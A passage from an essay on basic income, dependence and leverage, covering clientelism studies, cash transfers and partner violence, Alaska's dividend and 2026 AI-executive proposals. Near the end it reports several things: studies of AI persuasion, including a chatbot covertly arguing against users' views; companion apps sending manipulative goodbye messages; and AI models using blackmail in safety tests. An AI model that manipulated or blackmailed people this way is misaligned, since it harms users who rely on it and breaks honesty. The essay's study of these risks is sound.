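Rainfall provided a second test. When a municipality's rainfall was one standard deviation lower, requests for favours rose by 2.3 points, or 13 percent. This fits the tank results, but drought may also change what politicians do, since people in drier places reported more offers of campaign handouts. The tanks are a clearer test of how families respond, because there were only about 14 in each municipality, probably too few to change politicians' behaviour when the average municipality had 49,000 people. For the same reason, the experiment can't show what mayors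 would do if everyone had a tank.

In *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*, Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom (2023) reproduced all the main results but questioned the finding that the effect was concentrated among people in regular contact with politicians. When they counted only weekly or daily contact as regular, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* (2023), the original researchers pointed out that this moved people with monthly contact into the comparison group, which hid part of the effect. Only 98 people had daily contact, too few to show much. When the researchers kept people with monthly contact separate, requests fell by 16.3 points in that group and by 7.5 points among people with weekly or more frequent contact. Ma and her co-authors found the reply convincing. The people who saw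 politicians most often seem to have responded less, which is slightly awkward, but the difference could be due to chance. Some may also have been activists who would have supported their candidate anyway.

### Grants and the opposition in Uganda

A one-off grant may have had a similar effect in northern Uganda. In 2008 the government offered groups of young adults money to start trades such as carpentry and tailoring. *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2017) compared 265 groups that won a lottery for the grants with 270 that lost. The grants averaged $382 per person, about a year's income, and officials had no way to take the money back. Four years later, the winners earned 38 percent more than the losers.

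Sixteen percent of recipients said they had voted for the opposition in the 2011 presidential election, compared with 12 percent of the others. The share who had worked to get the opposition elected rose from 4 to 7 percent. The government had presumably hoped that recipients would be grateful, and President Yoweri Museveni's party, in power since the 1980s, controlled most of the jobs, contracts and cash gifts that Ugandan politicians hand out. Recipients' opinions of the ruling party hardly changed. Blattman and colleagues suggest that people who could support themselves felt freer to act on views they already held.

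This result is tentative because the researchers hadn't planned the test in advance, they relied on people's own reports of how they voted, and the findings are sensitive to assumptions about participants they couldn't trace. Recipients were also more likely to know a politician they could turn to for help (30 percent, compared with 23 percent). They don't seem to have escaped patronage, though someone with several patrons may depend less on any one of them.

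People who missed out on a grant may also have hoped for money later, and so told interviewers they supported the president. In that case, the grants may not have changed anyone's vote, but the answers would suggest that the hope of a government payment made people careful about what they said, which is also a form of dependence.

The published version of the study, *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018), is more cautious. It describes the increase in opposition support as slight and gives two other possible explanations. Recipients may not have credited the government with the programme, or group members may have influenced one another's politics.

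### Payments that win votes for the government

Elsewhere, government payments have often helped the politicians in charge. *Do anti-poverty policies sway voters?* (Araújo, 2021) combined 35 estimates from ten studies of conditional cash transfers, which typically require parents to keep their children in school or take them to a clinic. On average, the payments raised support for incumbents. *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders' Electoral Fortunes?* (Rendleman and Yoder, 2025) found that American governors won more votes after introducing a tax credit for low-paid workers, though the effect faded after a few years.

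Such results don't show that recipients had become dependent. They might have been grateful for money they had already received, or thought a government with good policies deserved another term. They might also have feared losing the money, and of these motives only fear gives a politician leverage.

Voters' gratitude for payments should last even after a party can no longer stop them. This seems to have happened in Italy, where the Democratic Party introduced a tax credit in 2014. Vannutelli found that the party's share of the vote rose by 0.18 points for each additional 1 percent of people who received the credit. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that the party was still doing better in places with more recipients in 2019, after it had lost power. The gains were also larger where recipients were better off, but if people had voted out of fear of losing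 the money, the gains should have been larger where recipients had less to fall back on.

People who approve of a policy may reward the government for it even if they receive nothing themselves. Recipients who support the government because they fear losing their payments would probably switch to a new party when it took control of the money. They would probably also stop worrying about politicians once the law reliably protected the payments. Researchers could test this by following the same recipients through a change of government.

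If people think an official will remove them from a programme for voting the wrong way, as some Venezuelans feared with their food boxes, the official has leverage over them. Someone who votes for a party because its rival would abolish the programme for everyone is instead choosing between policies.

### When the neighbours are secure too

A national payment can weaken local politicians who don't control it. Brazil's federal government pays poor families a cash transfer called Bolsa Família. In *Undermining Clientelism with Collective Confidence*, Jonathan Phillips (2025) surveyed people in 27 northeastern municipalities and compared recipients with eligible families on the waiting list. Recipients were more likely to reject a hypothetical offer to buy their vote, but they voted much like those still waiting. But in places where more people received the payment, both recipients and non-recipients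 turned against the local incumbents.

Phillips thinks this is because opposing a mayor who will probably win is risky. When enough people are secure enough to vote against him, he is more likely to lose, so joining them becomes less risky for others. The formula from the first section shows how this could help even someone who gets no money. A person whose income could fall from 2,000 to 600 a month has a limit of 0.96 if they think there is an 80 percent chance that the mayor will win and punish them. If their neighbours' new security lowers that chance to 40 percent, the limit drops to 0.48.

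Phillips's evidence for this explanation is preliminary. The explanation also can't be complete, since the water tanks seem to have changed votes even though each municipality had only about 14 of them. But if he is partly right, a trial that pays a few scattered people will underestimate the effect of paying everyone, much as a small trial can miss an effect on wages. He also notes that mayors can still bargain with things the payment doesn't replace, such as health care and clean water.

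### A woman's own income

Someone who relies on a partner for money can come under the same kind of pressure as a miner in a company house. *The Effect of Female Economic Empowerment Interventions* (Eggers del Campo and Steinert, 2022) describes two opposing theories about what happens when a woman in this position gets her own income. One is that she can leave more easily, so her partner has to treat her better. The other, which researchers call backlash, is that a man who feels he has lost his role as provider may use violence to reassert his authority.

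Some men also use violence to get money. Eggers del Campo and Steinert describe research from rural India in which husbands beat their wives to extract dowry payments from the wives' families, and women from richer families were at greater risk. The formula used so far covers only the threat to cut off an income, but a man who can no longer make that threat may still be able to frighten his partner in other ways.

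Eggers del Campo and Steinert combined 19 randomised trials of programmes to improve women's finances, such as job training, farm support, small loans and savings accounts. Across the 44,772 participants, all in low- and middle-income countries, physical, sexual and emotional violence fell overall. The effect may have been larger when programmes also included training about gender roles.

The results for cash are similar. According to the research agenda *Cash Transfers and Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) in Low- and Middle-Income Settings*, Baranov and colleagues (2021) pooled 14 studies of cash transfers. Physical or sexual violence fell by an average of 4 percentage points, emotional violence by 2 and controlling behaviour by 4. Much of the research on cash and partner violence comes from government programmes in Latin America, so the averages may not hold elsewhere.

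Some women also ended up worse off, which the averages don't show. In a few of the trials that Eggers del Campo and Steinert reviewed, men became more controlling or took charge of the money. Backlash seems to depend partly on men's attitudes. Atkinson and colleagues (2005), whom the review cites, found that violence rose with a woman's share of household income only if her husband held traditional views about gender.

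### Better bargaining or less stress

A fall in violence doesn't prove that women gained bargaining power. Being short of money puts couples under stress, so extra income may make a man less likely to lash out even if his partner is no freer to leave and her safety still depends on his temper.

Suppose a woman has a standard of living worth 1,000 a month with her partner and would have 400 without him. Her limit, which measures how much she would put up with to keep his support, is 0.92. If he gets a pay rise that lifts her standard of living to 1,200, they may argue less, but her limit rises to 1.10 because she has more to lose. If the extra 200 is instead her own money, which she would keep if she left, she has 1,200 with him and 600 without him. Her limit then falls to 0.69, although the household is only as well off as it would be with his pay rise.

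Even if he takes her 200 every month, she would still have 600 if she left, so the limit is 0.51. The money doesn't make her better off while she stays, but it weakens his threat to stop supporting her. This gives a controlling man a reason to have the money paid into an account that only he can use.

Eggers del Campo and Steinert cite evidence for both explanations. In Peru, Perova (2010) found that a cash transfer reduced violence most among women whose prospects outside the relationship had improved more than their lives within it. In the United States, Aizer (2010) found that violence fell as the gap between men's and women's wages narrowed. Both findings suggest that bargaining power matters. Other research suggests that violence also falls when a household's overall finances improve, probably because stress decreases.

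A more direct test would randomly assign the same payment to the woman in some couples and to the man in others. If less stress were the whole explanation, violence should fall by about the same amount in both groups. If bargaining also mattered, violence should fall more when the woman got the money.

### From mayors and husbands to firms and states that use AI

These findings probably apply best when someone controls help that people need only occasionally. Families who can get through a bad month without emergency aid have less reason to do what the official in charge of it wants, whether or not that official uses AI to decide who gets it.

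These findings are harder to apply to a government that pays everyone's basic income. The tanks made families less dependent on mayors because a charity supplied them and the mayors couldn't take them away. Bolsa Família may have weakened mayors for a similar reason, but that doesn't show whether recipients became more dependent on the federal government. People also can't store most of what a large firm or state might cut off. A family can keep months of water beside the house, but it can't store months of electricity or access to a bank.

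A secret ballot also protected the Brazilian voters. A government that used AI to search people's messages and payments might guess who opposed it without seeing how anyone voted, and could then threaten something other than their income. People in both Brazil and Uganda also had an opposition to support, whereas customers of a firm that handles nearly all of a country's payments may have no rival to switch to.

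The mayors had little reason to respond to 14 tanks, but a powerful firm or government would notice if millions of people suddenly depended on it less. It might then try to regain its leverage by making their alternatives worse, as Caribbean planters did after emancipation.

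## Who controls the basic income, and how it can be made hard to withdraw

People who live on a basic income depend on whoever can stop it. Someone whose basic income lets them defy an employer may not dare to defy the government that pays it, especially if AI has taken most of the jobs they could turn to instead. A badly designed payment could even leave people less able to refuse demands than they were without it.

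The worker in the earlier examples earns 2,000 a month, receives a basic income of 900 and would have 600 from other sources after losing both. An employer who controls only the wage can get the worker to accept demands of up to 0.66. For a government that controls only the basic income, the limit is ln(2,900/2,000), or 0.37. But if the same party controls both, refusing would leave the worker with 600 instead of 2,900, and the limit rises to ln(2,900/600), or 1.58. Before the basic income, the limit was 1.20, because the worker had 2,000 a month while obeying instead of 2,900.

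A government that pays a basic income could also cut off a person's wages if it employed them or could tell private employers whom to dismiss. A company could cut off both if it paid people's wages and ran the accounts that received their basic income. Coal companies had a similar hold over mining families because they controlled the job, the house and the store.

Three safeguards can weaken the threat. Suppose someone without a job has 1,500 a month, including the 900 basic income. If they are sure the government can stop the payment, they will accept demands of up to 0.92. If a constitutional right convinces them that only one threat in ten would succeed, the limit falls to 0.09. If the government has to keep paying for six months while a court hears the case, they lose money for only half of the first year, and the average limit over that year is 0.46. If three unconnected bodies each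 pay 300, any one of them acting alone can get the person to accept demands only up to 0.22.

These figures are about threats to a single person. A government that cuts everybody's payment gains no hold over any individual, because obeying wouldn't spare them the cut. It can still pressure voters as a group by warning that payments will shrink if they elect someone else.

### Who owns the assets

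Trammell and Ho sort proposals for sharing the wealth from AI by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the shares, machines and other assets that produce income. Philanthropy gives them the least, followed by a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and universal basic capital, which gives every person income-earning assets of their own. Capital that citizens can physically switch off gives them the most. The table adds free public services and payment by several independent bodies.

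| Design | Who holds the assets | Who can stop the money or service | What a citizen could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Wealthy donors | Each donor | Look for another donor |
| Basic income | Mostly private owners, whom the state taxes | The government | Vote, protest or sue |
| Free public services | The state or its contractors | The agency that runs each service | Vote, sue or pay for a private alternative |
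| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The government or the fund's managers | Vote for politicians who will run the fund differently |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | The company, by paying no dividend, or whoever keeps the share register | Vote as a shareholder, sue or sell |
| Capital with off switches | Each citizen | The same parties, at greater risk to themselves | Switch the machines off |
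| Several independent payers | Each payer or its funders | Each payer, but only for its own part | Live on the rest while disputing the cut |

A basic income gives citizens no say in companies beyond their vote for the politicians who tax and regulate them. Recipients could also lose years of payments to a lender if they borrow against them. Trammell and Ho suggest that the law might restrict such borrowing, as it already stops Americans from borrowing against Social Security.

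A sovereign wealth fund lets the state influence companies as a shareholder as well as through the law, and the state still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. But the same government may choose the investments, vote the shares and pay out the basic income. It would also profit when the companies it regulates do well, which could make it reluctant to restrain them.

Under universal basic capital, people would receive regular income from shares they own instead of from the government. If shares paid 4 percent a year, each person would need 270,000 worth of them to receive 900 a month. A person who sold them all to pay a hospital bill would lose that income for good. A violent partner or an impatient creditor could also demand the shares, which would be worth much more than one month's basic income.

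A ban on selling the shares would prevent this, but it would also stop people from cashing them in to start a business or move away from someone who mistreats them. Limiting how much each person could sell per year might be a reasonable compromise. Somebody would still have to keep a register of owners, and a government could order the registrar to freeze a person's shares, much as Canada had banks freeze protesters' accounts. Property rights would help shareholders in court, but not if the government ignored the ruling.

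Small shareholders may also have little say in practice, because millions of them would have to agree on how to vote. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratically run fund that used its votes forcefully might give citizens more control over companies than individually held shares would. They also ask why the state shouldn't simply pay cash and let people buy shares themselves. One answer is that many people would save too little. Another is that widespread ownership protects everyone, including people who wouldn't have bought shares, from a few owners who could use their wealth to dominate politics.

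### Letting citizens switch the machines off

Trammell and Ho use an off switch, or "kill switch", to illustrate the most direct control over capital. Each citizen would own part of some valuable equipment, fitted with a device that let them direct it, shut it down or destroy it. This would give citizens back something like the power to strike. They could impose losses on a government or company that carried out a threat, though the switch wouldn't give them a better fallback.

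A switch that let citizens stop automated factories would also be dangerous. If a country's factories stopped whenever a quarter of citizens withdrew their permission, a determined quarter, or a hacker imitating them, could use the threat of a shutdown to extort everyone else. If stopping the factories took three-quarters of citizens, the switch would not protect a persecuted minority. Devices that pause machines would be much safer than devices that destroy them, but a long enough pause at a power station can also kill people.

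Citizens would need enough in reserve to outlast the machines' operators, as in any strike against whoever supplies their food. The operators would also have physical access to the equipment, so citizens would need a reliable way to check that nobody had disconnected the switches.

### Free services and several payers

Free services protect people from rising prices better than a fixed cash payment does. How much leverage they give the state depends on how easily it can deny them to one person. Officials can't easily threaten to keep someone off a bus that anyone can board, because the driver doesn't check names. A free flat gives the state more leverage, much as company housing does for an employer. The state can evict one tenant and leave the neighbours alone, and that tenant loses far more than a month's cash.

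Splitting a cash payment among several bodies makes it harder to withdraw only if those bodies are independent. If they all relied on the same identity check, or paid into the same bank account, one official or one error could still cut off everything. In India, pensions, wages and food rations come from different programmes, but many of them depend on the same Aadhaar identity database. The bodies might also agree to punish the same people. A person paid by three bodies could face a small demand from each, though refusing any one of them would put much less money at risk.

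### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has sent its residents a yearly payment from its oil wealth since 1982. The Permanent Fund Dividend, or PFD, is much too small to live on, but it is a good test of how well the law can protect a payment that everyone receives.

According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund by amending the state constitution in 1976. At least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues goes into it, and nobody can spend the principal (the money saved) without another amendment. In 1980 the legislature decided to pay dividends based on how long people had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated equal protection, so the first dividends, paid in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone.

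A formula in state law sets the dividend. The state takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the past five years, sets aside half of that for dividends and divides it equally among those eligible. Total dividends therefore equal slightly more than half of an average year's income. Using five years of income keeps one bad year in the markets from eliminating the payment.

In 2016 Alaska's legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, the amount the formula was expected to produce. Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget crisis, vetoed part of it, leaving $695.65 million. Legislators could have restored the money with a three-quarters majority but never held a vote. Each eligible Alaskan got $1,022, about half of what they had expected. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that this was by far his hardest decision as governor, but that future dividends depended on it.

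State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature make the dividend automatic, so the governor couldn't veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. Alaska's constitution generally bars the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to control spending. The judges held that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for income paid out of it. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can cut it.

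The Alaska Supreme Court's ruling on the governor's dividend veto also covered a cut that the legislature made in 2017, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017). The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes a complaint that the governor and legislature could now ignore the dividend formula even though it was still law.

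In 2026 Alaska's legislature set the amount of the dividend in a bill. Nearly 600,000 people were due to get $1,000 plus a $200 energy relief payment, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The 1982 dividend was also $1,000, but a dollar bought far more then. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that cutting the dividend to fund the government makes it harder for poorer and middle-income families to pay their bills. An equal cut takes a larger share of their income, since $1,000 is 5 percent of a $20,000 income and half a percent of a $200,000 one.

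Alaska's constitution protects the savings much better than the payments. A governor needs the support of only slightly more than a quarter of legislators to keep a cut in place, and if the legislature approves nothing, nobody gets paid. The payment would be safer if it continued automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it. But the framers' worry would then be more serious, because a state short of money would have to cut schools or raise taxes before it touched the dividend.

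The US Supreme Court did stop Alaska from paying some residents more than others. When Walker halved the dividend in 2016, the cut fell on everybody, and he couldn't offer to spare his supporters. Officials still have to decide who has been a resident for the whole qualifying year, which leaves some room for error or favouritism, but they don't judge whether someone is poor enough or is looking for work.

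Alaska's payment is too small to show what would happen if people relied on one to survive. An extra $1,200 a year is $100 a month, which would lower the worker's limit in the example only from 1.20 to 1.10. White (2026), in *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, reports a financial adviser's suggestion to divide the money equally between spending, saving and splurging. People would probably fight much harder for money they needed for food, though by then they might also have more reason to fear the government.

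### One protected payment or many competing providers

Pettit and Lovett favour a basic income partly because it takes away welfare officials' power to judge who deserves help. Drugge notes in *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* that some republicans would also write it into the constitution, so that a new majority couldn't easily withdraw it.

Taylor argues in *Donation without Domination* (2018) that state support leaves the poor relying on one enormous provider. It also tends to displace private charity, and he cites estimates that private giving falls by 50 to 73 cents for each dollar the state spends. People receive more help overall, but a larger share of it comes from the government.

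Taylor's alternative is to have many charities compete to help people, with heavy public subsidies. He accepts that a single rich benefactor can be a tyrant. In the 1880s George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town in Illinois where his workers had indoor plumbing, free schools and a lake. Pullman also banned alcohol, had homes inspected for cleanliness and kept out other charities, which might have weakened his control. Taylor blames Pullman's control on the lack of other places to get help, and thinks competition would have prevented it.

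To create that competition, the state would apply antitrust law to charities so that they couldn't agree on whom to help or on what terms. It would also publish comparisons of what each one offered, pay for people to move to places with more providers, and run its own service where there were too few. The subsidies could go straight to charities or to donors. One version would give people vouchers to donate, with larger ones for people on lower incomes, so that the rich didn't decide which charities survived.

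In the example, a person who lost 900 a month from one charity but found the same support elsewhere a month later would accept demands of only about 0.08, averaged over a year. This protects the person slightly better than the constitutional right that failed one time in ten.

However, charities may not compete for poor people as shops compete for customers. A shop earns money from each customer, while a charity with a fixed budget spends money on each person it helps. Charities would have a stronger reason to compete if recipients chose which charity the government paid, but it might then be simpler to give recipients the cash. Some groups might also find no charity willing to help them. Taylor mentions sex offenders, and would protect them through rules against discrimination and the state's own service.

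The subsidies are a bigger problem, because competition reduces the power of each provider much more than it reduces the power of the state that funds them. If charities relied on public money, a government could weaken all of them by cutting it, or might threaten one that helped its opponents. Vouchers would make it harder to single out a charity, but a legislature could still reduce their value.

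Taylor grants that because everyone gets the same amount, a basic income is simpler to run and easier to check, and that it leaves fewer opportunities for corruption. His main objection is the cost. Dividing all American social spending except health care equally among the population would have given each person about $5,600 in 2013, when the poverty line for a single adult was about $12,000. Voters might also bring back conditions on the payment if they saw some people living on it without working. A constitutional guarantee could prevent that, but it is even harder to pass than an ordinary law.

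He doesn't decide which system would protect the poor better overall, though he thinks either would be better than a traditional welfare state. He also warns that switching to charities might make a basic income harder to introduce later, because a government could turn existing benefits into a basic income by adding a small universal payment and raising it over time.

The two sides are partly worried about different threats. A constitutional basic income is good at preventing an official from singling someone out, as Alaska's equal dividend suggests. It does less against a government strong enough to change or ignore the constitution, and independent payers with their own assets would be more useful there. A country could have both, with a modest universal payment from the state and further support from bodies the government doesn't fund.

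### What AI company leaders proposed in 2026

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large share of workers would probably need long-term income support. He suggested a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and mentioned universal capital accounts as an alternative. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also committed $200 million, though few details were available.

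If taxes funded the basic income, politicians would control the payments and private owners would keep the capital. Capital accounts could give people more control, but Amodei doesn't explain who would hold the assets or whether people could sell them. He does warn that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He also proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. That could help someone challenge a decision to stop their payments, provided a court acted before their money ran out.

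Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told The Atlantic in May that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He preferred a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of AI computing power. People who owned compute would still depend on the company that ran the data centre, which could presumably lock them out.

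OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a sovereign wealth fund, as one of several exploratory ideas that the company invites others to change. According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to start the fund. It could invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Who could stop the payments would depend on who ran the fund and what the law required them to pay.

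Altman has since suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to a US fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) puts OpenAI's own offer at 1 to 5 percent and reports that talks with the White House had lasted more than a year. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has also discussed a public stake and that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half, but that no legal mechanism existed in June.

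A 5 percent stake in OpenAI, at a company value of $850 billion, is worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would receive $5. A 50 percent stake would pay $50. Norway's fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, which would pay each Norwegian about $12,000 a year at the same rate. Shares in other AI companies would add to the American payment, and all of these companies might grow enormously, but at today's values OpenAI's donation would give people almost no protection from a threat to their wages.

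Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" in a world where work is optional. As Knight quotes him, he expects no poverty and "no need to save money". He does not say in those remarks who would own the machines or send the payments. If people saved nothing and the payments stopped, they would have nothing of their own to live on while they fought to restore them. A small amount of savings may be the simplest protection against whoever controls a basic income.

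### The critics of these plans

AI companies might gain more from a public fund than the public would. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want one to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owned their shares would lose money whenever it restricted them, and voters who received dividends might object to the restrictions. Futurism criticises OpenAI for tying people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The fund could reduce that risk by buying shares in many kinds of business, but citizens would then receive a smaller part of any gains from AI.

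In *Beyond Redistribution*, Liu accepts that a basic income would help people who lose their jobs, but argues that technology executives use the idea to make automation look inevitable, when in fact managers decide what to automate. Shops that installed self-checkout machines, for example, chose to save on staff by getting customers to do the work. If the state promises to support everyone who loses a job, companies can automate more aggressively while their owners keep control of the technology and the data. She would rather give workers a say through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide bargaining.

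Her criticism applies to a tax-funded basic income like the one Amodei describes, and only slightly less to a fund with 5 percent of the shares, since other owners could outvote it. Owning half the shares, as in Sanders's plan, would give the public real control. But if the government both voted those shares and sent out the dividends, it would be closer to the single controller in the example, with a limit of 1.58. Giving citizens their own voting shares would reduce that danger, though they would then need to act together to use that control.

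Liu's remedies depend on workers still being hard to replace. This is a reason to give workers a say early, and perhaps to make that say a legal right that doesn't depend on their ability to strike.

Conservatives object to a different kind of dependence. Bandoch and Corinth (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, warn that an alliance of Democrats and technology companies could create an entitlement costing trillions of dollars a year. They expect it to raise prices, discourage work and make it harder for people to move up economically. They prefer work incentives, training and apprenticeships.

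They use "dependence" mainly to mean that people would stop supporting themselves. But people who gave up work because of the payment would also be easier for the government to pressure, since they would have no wage to fall back on, and easier still if their skills had faded. The American trial of $1,000 a month suggests that only a few in a hundred would stop working, although a permanent payment might have a larger effect.

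A basic income that people can add to their wages gives them two separate sources of money, which is safer than relying on just one. Training and apprenticeships could help them keep earning wages, but only as long as employers still want to hire people.

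## Power over people that an income does not remove

Someone with a good wage and a well-protected basic income may still obey a government that can imprison them or a blackmailer who can ruin their reputation. The formula from the first section leaves these threats out, because it counts only lost income. If h stands for any other harm the person expects, measured on the same scale, they will comply as long as

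c ≤ p × (ln(V/u) + h).

A basic income brings V and u closer together, which shrinks the first term in the brackets, but it doesn't change h. Even if refusing cost the person no money, they would still accept demands of up to p × h. A government that watches people closely can also raise p, the chance that it catches and punishes anyone who refuses. Persuasion instead lowers c, how much the person minds doing what someone wants.

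### Persuasion

The worker with a basic income of 900 accepts demands of up to 0.66, so they would refuse an act they minded at c = 0.80. If an AI system convinces them that the act is less bad than they thought, and c falls to 0.60, they will comply even though their finances haven't changed.

AI systems can be very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points further towards the position they were defending than a non-political chat did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters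 did.

The advantage seems to come from speed. The AI systems sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

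Most of the persuasive effect of talking to AI fades within months. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The effect lasts long enough to influence an election, but not to change most people's politics permanently.

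AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. Effects on opinions and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues let some participants donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave only 7 pence more.

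The researchers had paid all these people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let people talk about whatever they liked. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

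This shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, that was about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The stealthy chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants in its group never encountered the subject. Those who did changed their views only slightly. People in this group were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues think a company that wanted a large effect would have to argue more openly, which would make it easier to catch. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that trained its model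 to persuade might do better.

Where voters can repeal a basic income, an AI company that disliked the taxes that fund it could try to turn them against it. This evidence suggests the company would struggle to do so secretly through everyday chats, but might succeed if people chose to discuss the issue with its chatbot.

A secure income offers little protection against persuasion. It might give people more time to check what they hear, if they suspected they needed to. Giving everyone enough money to buy the best AI wouldn't solve the problem either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the firms that build AI systems can decide which positions the systems argue for, so they could favor one side of a debate even if both sides had equal access.

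### Emotional reliance

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The company that runs it can raise the price, change its personality or close the account. For someone with few friends, the alternative is loneliness, which a basic income doesn't directly relieve. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, felt sad about confiding in software because there seemed to be nobody else.

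Some companies already use attachment to keep people online. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps. When users said goodbye, five responded with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and these messages increased engagement. A few more minutes of someone's attention is a small demand, but a company could use the same methods to sell things or get people to reveal more about themselves.

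The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). (Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, gives the number as 15,925.) A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice.

Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The survey can't show whether AI made them lonely, whether lonely people turned to AI, or whether something else explains both. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most had someone other than an AI to turn to.

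An experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 active ChatGPT users agreed to stop using AI assistants and were randomly assigned to do so for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. Some asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. But most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the result may not apply to people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

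*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. Those who stayed heavily involved tended to have lower well-being a year later, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The study also didn't assign people to use the site more or less, so other problems in their lives may explain part of the link. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using the site by then, which suggests that many people can leave, but the heaviest users were the least likely to stop.

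Other findings are more favourable to AI companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study in which talking to one eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial with 183 participants in which word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion. But a companion that helps its user can still give its operator leverage over them, just as company housing gave mine owners leverage over the families it sheltered.

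A secure income could let people work less and see their friends more. The American recipients of $1,000 a month gained some leisure, but the trial doesn't show that they relied less on software for company. An income that replaced a job might even increase that reliance, because people who stop working lose daily contact with colleagues.

### Private information

To blackmail someone, a person has to learn a secret, work out who would care about it and convince the victim that paying or obeying will keep it quiet. AI could make the first two steps much easier, because software can search years of messages for signs of an affair, an illness or a debt, and then identify the victim's relatives and colleagues.

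Many people now tell chatbots things they would hide from others. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a survey of young people in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start told chatbots more about themselves a year later. These findings suggest that a company, a dishonest employee or a hacker could learn a lot from what people tell chatbots, though neither study found anyone using it for blackmail. AI models have also used blackmail in some safety tests with invented scenarios.

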